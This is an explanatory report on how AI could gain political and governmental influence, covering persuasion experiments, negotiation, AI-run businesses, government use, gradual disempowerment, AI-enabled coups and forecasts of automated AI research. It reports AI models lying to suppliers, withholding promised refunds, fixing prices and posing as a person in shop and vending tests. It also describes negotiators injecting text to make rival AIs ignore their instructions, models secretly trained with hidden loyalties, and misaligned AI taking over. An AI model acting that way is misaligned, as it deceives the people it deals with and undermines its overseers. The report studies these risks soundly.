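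Even so, AI reached expert level at this kind of persuasion before it reached human level at research. The last of these experiments ended in May 2026 and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.8 wrote the two research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. People who discussed the petition with an AI were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral conversation with one, by 12.8 percentage points in one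 experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects had no detectable correlation. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. It added 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who didn't.

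Getting supporters to vote may therefore be a different task from converting opponents, and most persuasion experiments provide little evidence about turnout. Signing a petition is also much easier than volunteering for a campaign or switching parties.

In one experiment from the comparison with human experts, AI and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

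### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience, whereas a campaign or an AI company would have to find people willing to listen. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* describes experiments by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, the first with 5,150 people, that also considered how hard it is to get voters to engage. Political chatbots have substantially less influence because it is difficult to attract large numbers of people to them.

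Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of this, a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them finished with one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

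Velez and colleagues report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted support by about 21 percentage points, compared with an estimated shift of about 1 point for hidden persuasion (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

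The chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject related to jobs and money. After five weeks, just a third of users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the site, but 40% of users had still seen no mention of basic income by the end.

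Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result. Among people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. It was about 0.14 for those whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, which suggests that some of the effect fades quickly. The rest of the gap may arise because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation where the subject came up, compared with 212 in the open conversation. These comparisons are rough because the groups also differed in other ways.

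Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would lose more users and be easier for outside auditors to catch.

Other features of the experiment could make it underestimate the risk. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. They also studied one policy for eight weeks, whereas a company could influence what people read on many subjects for years. But the experiment could also overestimate the risk, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. The researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

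People seldom raise politics with AI themselves, though doing so could make persuasion easier. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. About one in 200 American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Campaigns can also approach voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that use AI to hold conversations by text message.

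### An illustrative calculation

This example uses assumed numbers, not experimental results, to show how reach, persuasion and fading combine. If a campaign's AI talks with 10% of voters and persuades 2% of them to switch sides, 0.2% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.4 percentage points. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the margin moves by about 0.13 points.

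In an election with a million voters, the campaign would talk to 100,000 people and 2,000 would switch, which would change the margin by 4,000 votes. After two-thirds of the effect had faded, the change would be about 1,300 votes. This would not change the result of most elections, but it would decide a very close one. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

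In this calculation, talking to half of all voters instead of a tenth would raise the lasting change from 0.13 points to about 0.67, and so would making each conversation five times as effective. A campaign could also save its conversations for the last few days, so that less of the effect fades before the vote. But every campaign would want to do this, and voters will tolerate only so many messages.

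The calculation also assumes that nobody responds. Opponents could use the same tools or attack the chatbot's credibility, and most persuasion experiments include no such opponent. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and a short warning about the model's political bias made it less persuasive.

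Even if a chatbot decided an election, the candidate would gain power, not the chatbot. The winner would still have to get laws through a legislature and get officials to carry them out, which takes skills that a short conversation with a voter doesn't test.

### Negotiation and alliances

The best-known test of AI in negotiation used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They make deals in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can break their promises, so each one needs allies but must also judge when those allies will betray them.

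In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to support those moves. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero's success is weaker evidence of diplomatic skill than it sounds. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues analysed two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually won, but mainly through tactics, and it was weaker at persuasion and deception. Diplomacy also has a small board, fixed rules and a clear winner. An AI negotiating a coalition government would have to work out what each party really wanted and which promises its members would accept.

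Newer experiments have used general-purpose language models. In a 2025 competition organised by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other well over 100,000 times. Warm negotiators reached agreement more often, much as warm people do. Some entrants succeeded by including text designed to make the other AI reveal its position or ignore its own instructions, a tactic with no close equivalent among people. A government that used AI to negotiate would need protection from such tactics.

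### Running an organisation and judging policy

Administration involves many small decisions over a long time, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, and the shop lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

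With newer models and better software, a later version of the shop mostly stopped selling at a loss. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents from an imaginary board of directors. People who deal with a government have much more to gain from deceiving it than the reporters had from deceiving the shop.

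Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models. Some of its methods would be alarming in a public official. It lied to suppliers to get better prices and promised customers refunds it never paid. In a version with several competing businesses, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. This is a form of alliance-building, but the simulation had no regulator to stop it.

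Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the results are now more useful as examples of possible failures than as a measure of current abilities. The model that ran the first shop was too eager to please its customers, while the newer Opus 4.6 pursued profit at their expense. An AI administrator would have to avoid both faults, and a higher profit in the simulation is not evidence that it could.

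Policy judgment is harder to test than business management because a government has no equivalent of profit, but researchers can score one part of it, forecasting. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models and people on the probabilities they give for future events. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. If the trend at that time continued, models would match superforecasters around late 2026.

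An AI that forecasts well would be a useful adviser, but its predictions would be easier to check than its policy recommendations. If it predicts that unemployment will rise next year, everyone can find out whether it was right. If it recommends a tax cut and unemployment falls, nobody can see what would have happened without the cut. Ministers also have to weigh conflicting aims, such as lower taxes and shorter hospital waiting lists, and there is no correct answer to score an AI's choice against.

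## How AI is already used in politics and government

Experiments test what AI can do under conditions researchers have arranged. In real politics, its influence also depends on what people let it do. It therefore helps to sort its uses by who makes the final decision: campaign staff who use AI to deliver their message, officials who can reject its drafts and advice, or the AI itself when it decides individual cases.

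### Campaigns and covert propaganda

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters got a phone call in an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. State officials estimated that it reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily, and nobody has shown that the call stopped anyone from voting.

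Other campaigns have used AI openly. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered about 8,600 questions from the public. He came fifth out of 56 candidates and later won a seat in Japan's national parliament. His party, Team Mirai, builds AI tools for talking to voters. The avatar may have helped him, but so may the publicity it attracted. Voters have shown less interest in candidates who offer to hand decisions over to AI. Steve Endacott, who stood in Britain's 2024 general election as "AI Steve", received 179 votes. His chatbot was supposed to gather residents' opinions and guide his votes in Parliament.

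Covert campaigns are harder to study, because most of the evidence comes from companies that have caught someone misusing their products. In May 2024 OpenAI described five such campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated them on a six-level scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. They produced plenty of text in several languages, but few real people seem to have shared it.

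Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 did somewhat better. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fabricate "leaked" documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments drew little attention.

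The number of articles measures output and, to a small extent, how easily some outlets accept contributions. An official denial is better evidence of reach, since somebody in government thought the claim worth answering. But neither shows that anyone changed their mind. The Russian operation also depended on older methods, including an office, employees and forged documents, so it is hard to say how much of its reach came from AI. OpenAI can only report the operations it detects among its own users, so a more successful campaign that used an open model might not appear in its reports.

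The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 have provided little more evidence so far. The data on campaign text messages and on requests to Claude for voting advice cover how AI was used, but not what effect it had. Measuring the effect on turnout would take a randomised trial checked against the official records of who voted. American campaigns have run such trials for years with letters and phone calls, but the records take months to compile.

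### Drafting laws and advising officials

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 Schneier on Security essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, surveys how AI is used across the branches of government. According to the essay, the first law written entirely by AI was passed in Brazil in 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, had asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and the council passed it unanimously. Rosário revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it, and said the council would never have voted on it if he had told them first.

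ChatGPT's part in this was small, because Rosário chose the subject and his colleagues could have rejected the text. But its draft was good enough for a city council, even though the 2023 model could do very little AI research. Rosário worried about how his colleagues would react to the use of AI.

AI use has since become common. Schneier on Security reports that by the end of 2024, 20% of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI and another 40% were considering it. The French government had by then built LLaMandement, a model that summarises parliamentary amendments for the officials who have to prepare responses. A single budget can attract thousands of amendments. A tool like this leaves every decision with people, but an official who reads only the summary will miss whatever it omits.

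The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to draft laws, track their effects through court rulings and public services, and suggest amendments. Before the system existed, the government forecast that it would make lawmaking 70% faster, though faster lawmaking doesn't necessarily produce good laws. In June 2025 the country's prime minister also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Advisory members don't vote, so its influence would depend on how often ministers changed a decision because of its advice.

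Judges and ministers have begun to consult chatbots too. A Colombian judge became the first to do so publicly in 2023. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", to check the word's ordinary meaning. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT for second opinions, and was heavily criticised for it. All three volunteered this information. Schneier on Security points out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such use, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

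An adviser can gain power without any change in the rules if it produces more than people can check. *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security in September 2025, describes a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk had led. Officials intended to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. If a lawyer needed two hours to check each proposed deletion, checking 100,000 of them would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. An agency could hire enough lawyers to do that in a year. But if officials signed most of the deletions without reading them, the tool would in effect be making those decisions.

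Even so, people set the tool's aim. Schneier and Sanders call AI in this setting "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda", and note that Ireland has had people do a similar clean-up of its old laws without one. The people behind the tool also lost their position quickly. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

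### Deciding individual cases

The most famous AI administrator is Diella, which Albania presented as a government minister in September 2025. It had started that January as a chatbot on the state's public services website. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Edi Rama, assigned it to oversee all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

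More than a year later, Diella has the title but is not yet doing the job. In a speech published by the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect documents to bid. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, humans will still make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for first using AI in procurement.

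An AI that can't take bribes is not enough to keep tenders honest, because the people who run it still can, and they can choose what data it sees and which bids it flags. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Diella's own development was not among those tenders, and nobody has been convicted. Rama's figures also suggest that ordinary reforms can do a lot. He said that contracts negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year, a drop that owes little or nothing to Diella.

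Less conspicuous systems already affect far more people. American health insurers widely use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment, including for the roughly 30 million people whose Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, comes through a private company. In January 2026 the government began a trial in six states that brings AI screening to some treatments under traditional Medicare. The government pays the companies partly according to how much "wasteful" care they prevent, though a human clinician has to review each refusal. Critics call this a bounty on denying care. Schneier on Security observes that the same technology could just as well speed up approval of necessary treatment. People wrote the payment rule that determines which of these happens.

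A system doesn't need to be intelligent to have this kind of authority. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, used simple arithmetic to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation assigned them an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, and the government sent them a debt notice. The government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people this way before conceding in court that the method was unlawful.

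Robodebt was far less capable than Diella, but it had much more power over people's lives than Diella has had. Officials gave it that power because it was cheap and promised savings, and it kept that power for years because the people it harmed found it hard to challenge. Albania's government has much more capable technology available but still says that people will make the decisions. So a system's authority seems to depend more on what officials will accept than on its skill. This supports the view that AI could gain administrative influence before it can do human-level AI research. It doesn't mean that AI can govern well, as the harm from Robodebt shows.

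The campaigns, the deregulation tool and the benefit systems all served aims that people, not the AI, had set, sometimes badly. If influence means that an AI's own preferences shape the outcome, there is no clear example yet.

### How people could lose influence by delegating

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people can lose power even if AI does not want it, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They note that economies, cultures and states depend on human work and thought. People control these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have less visible control, because a government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate.

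Each step in the argument follows from ordinary competition. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its rivals have to do the same. A ministry uses AI to process claims, then to draft policy, because it is faster. As AI does more of the work, the state collects less of its revenue from wages and more from the owners of AI, so it has less to lose by ignoring ordinary citizens. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many have been slow to give their citizens a say. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost their other sources of influence over the government.

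When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in others. Companies that earn most of the money can spend it on lobbying for rules that suit them. AI that produces most of the news and entertainment affects what voters want from those rules. Eventually officials may be unable to take a function back from AI, because nobody remembers how to perform it and a country that tried would fall behind its competitors.

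Most delegation to AI falls short of permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for that: people must lose real influence over important decisions, and they must have no realistic way of recovering it. Australia's courts and public inquiry dealt with Robodebt, so it met neither condition for long. People can also usually follow an adviser's advice without being disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, counts an individual's deference to AI as disempowering only when it distorts their view of reality or leads them to judge and act against their own values. By that standard, a minister who adopts a policy because a chatbot misrepresented the alternatives is disempowered, while accepting an accurate forecast does no such harm.

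The main criticism of the gradual disempowerment argument is that the process would concentrate power among a few people instead of taking it from everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages might disappear, but argues that somebody would still own the AI systems and receive the income they produced, and that governments could tax any wages the systems earned. It also argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and that an honest AI could warn them in time. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

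This seems right about the people at the top, provided their AI systems are honest with them. But the essay accepts that most citizens could lose their influence this way without anyone plotting to take it, which would already be a serious change in who governs.

The essay's other criticism is that a gradual process gives people time to notice what is happening and respond, with AI to help them. It also doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned for years while millions of AIs worked on alignment. Either they would solve the problem, or they would turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This second argument assumes automated research. Without it, moderately unreliable systems could stay in use for a long time, as Robodebt did.

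Commenters on the forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree about whether an AI that faithfully serves its user would be enough protection. Some argue that people don't want bad outcomes, so they will ask their AI what is likely to happen and what they can do about it. Others argue that people want contradictory things. Someone may want a good future but also want to avoid questioning their beliefs or upsetting their colleagues, and an obedient AI can satisfy the second wish while undermining the first. An official who asks for a quick justification of a decision already made will probably get one. A participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Such an AI would at least keep correction possible, but people would still have to want to correct it.

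In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the loss of control but hardly any that slows it, as if people would do nothing as they lost control of their institutions. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the history of weapons, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

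Albania is some evidence for this. Opposition members banged on their desks when Rama presented Diella to parliament, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses went to court to stop it, and DW reports that she is seeking €1 million in damages. The government rejects her claim. Neither protest has ended the project, and both were aimed at an AI with a face and a ministerial title. People have much less to protest about in an algorithm that ranks benefit claims, which may be why such systems spread with so little opposition.

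Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before any such AI exists. If so, a government might fall or impose sweeping controls because of what people believed about AI, without any AI having influenced a decision.

### How people could use AI to take power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a faster route to control of a government. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the constitutional court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to the reluctance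 of soldiers and police officers.

In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson explains that officials tend to question and delay legally doubtful orders, such as an order to carry out mass surveillance, so no single person can do whatever they like. Developers could build AI systems for complete obedience, and a leader who replaced the officials with such systems would no longer need to persuade anyone. The systems would only have to be good enough to keep the state working, not better than the people they replaced.

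A head of government could do this openly, by automating the army, police and civil service and putting the systems under one person's control. In a second method, someone at an AI company, or a spy with access to its models, could secretly train them to favour a particular person while they appear to serve their users. Governments would then install these systems in their own institutions. In a third, a company's leaders could keep a far more capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or develop weapons that nobody else can match.

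These methods depend on AI research to different degrees. A ruler who wants to replace officials needs AI that can do their work, which may not include designing better AI. Surveillance depends on AI research the least, because current models can already read and sort huge numbers of messages, which once took many informers. Replacing soldiers is much harder because it requires machines that can hold a street or a building. Secret loyalties don't strictly need automated research either, but it would make them easier to hide. Many engineers now work on each major model, and one of them might notice something odd in the training data and report it. If AI did that work, a single executive might be able to change the data without anyone noticing.

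Exclusive access is the method most closely tied to an intelligence explosion. Leading companies are usually no more than months apart, which is not enough for one to overpower a state. Automated research could turn a lead of months into the equivalent of several years. Davidson considers the software feedback loop the most politically destabilising kind of acceleration, because it needs no new factories or data centres that outsiders could see. A company might also keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them, leaving the rest of society with little idea of how capable they had become.

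| Route to power | Who gains | Does it need automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| AI campaigning and propaganda | The people who pay for it | No |
| Handing routine decisions to AI | Whoever sets the rules it follows | No |
| Gradual disempowerment of most citizens | Owners of AI and senior officials | Not at first, but AI must eventually do most kinds of work |
| Gradual disempowerment of everyone | No human | Almost certainly, since AI would have replaced people in nearly every role |
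| An obedient civil service and army | The ruler | No, but AI must do those jobs reliably |
| Secret loyalties | Whoever plants them | No, though it makes them easier to hide |
| Exclusive access to far better AI | A company's leaders or a government | Usually |

AI could also strengthen the institutions that such a plan would have to defeat. Davidson suggests democracies will need AI to keep up if events start to move ten times as fast. For instance, two governments might each explain their constraints to an AI and let the systems search thousands of possible treaties in a day before human leaders decide. Humans would keep some control, but only if each side could trust its own AI negotiator. A model with a secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in that role.

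People who use AI to seize power might lose it to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters have to trust AI with force and administration, and they can't easily ask other people to oversee it, because those people might stop the coup. If the AI had its own goals, only the few plotters would be left to oppose it, since they would already have removed everyone else who could refuse an order.

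## What researchers, forecasters and AI companies expect to come first

People who build AI see some of its progress before anyone else can test it, so their expectations are evidence, though weaker than a measurement. Most of their predicted dates are for the automation of AI research or of human work in general. Hardly anyone has asked them when AI will gain influence over governments.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

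*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found through papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Most declined, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who are interested in the subject.

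Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles on its own. Coding was the milestone they named most often. One professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Others were waiting for a model that could finish tasks that take a person 40 hours, or one that could train a small language model with almost no help.

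A PhD student set a harder test, in which an AI proposes the next general approach to refining models and shows that the approach works at a scale of about 30 billion weights. A-EVO Lab's system has since refined a model of that size without human help. That meets the engineering half of the test, but the system did not invent a new general approach. Fifteen participants also distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

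One researcher at an AI company argued that self-improvement requires much less than human-level research ability, because human time stops being a major limit on progress once a model can judge its own answers. This fits the theoretical case for improvement by search, but it assumes that the model judges well, and AI agents often judged poorly in tests of open-ended research.

Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen doubted for technical reasons that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Still, 20 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

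Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, but one participant said an academic who raised it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers thought they were better informed because they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. The interviews don't show how much each of these factors explains the disagreement. They also took place before most of the progress that has changed forecasters' minds in 2026.

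Participants discussed politics mainly as a consequence of automated research. Seventeen worried that laws and institutions would fall behind, and six worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to use systems that automate research only internally. None of the 14 main questions covered persuasion or whether AI might gain political influence first.

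### What the large surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest regular survey of AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. It paid respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation, which should have reduced the bias towards people with strong views. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

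The median forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents interpreted the questions differently, perhaps thinking of separate skills when asked about tasks and a whole working life when asked about occupations.

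The format of a question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen within a set number of years. Answers to the second version tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so it can measure the difference, but it can't tell which version reflects what people really believe.

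AI researchers in the survey also forecast when particular jobs could be automated. In the first edition, in 2016, the median respondent gave truck driving a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 10 years, surgery within 30, and AI research within 50. Companies are now trying to automate AI research before most other work. Chan and colleagues think they may succeed for reasons such as fast feedback and good records, which have little to do with how difficult researchers find the work.

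Some of the 2023 forecasts already look slow. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model (refine it with further training) by 2028, and agents were doing this by early 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not yet published the results in late 2025. That survey also predates most of the coding agents that now do research work.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters more often. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects that agreement by 2050 if it happens. To meet the definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no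 more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could automate AI research long before it met that standard in law, accounting and teaching.

This panel has also underestimated AI progress in coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published soon after the survey closed suggested that these forecasts were much too low.

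Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, when it had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone who was almost certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and so would answer 20% while giving rapid progress a chance of close to zero.

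### Current forecasts of automated research

The prominent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

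Their main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They then projected the new figures forward in several ways.

| Basis of the projection | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
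|---|---|
| Steady improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Rising benefit from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data about one company or on its staff's opinions. They also assume that the last tasks to be automated will not be much harder than the earlier ones. For example, Anthropic's figure for the share of work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% in November 2027. But people would still be supervising the work then, and deciding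 what to work on may be the last task they can hand over.

Chan and colleagues rely on task horizons instead. They note that horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, and tentatively conclude that AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, a horizon that doubled every three months would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by mid-2027, so their forecast leaves some room for delay. If it doubled every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach 500 hours in spring 2029. Both extrapolations assume that a 50% success rate is good enough and that the trend holds.

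The AI Futures Project used to depend on the same trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains that the project looked for alternatives because nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the added 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. Speedup is closer to what a company cares about, but measuring it usually depends on people's own estimates, which METR's first developer trial showed can be badly wrong.

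Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

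Patel concedes that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mostly wants a method that works, while mathematicians want to understand things. His example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Its main ingredients were known before it was published in 2017, and a friend of his thinks researchers could have combined them two years sooner. A very persistent AI with wide knowledge of the literature might find many such combinations.

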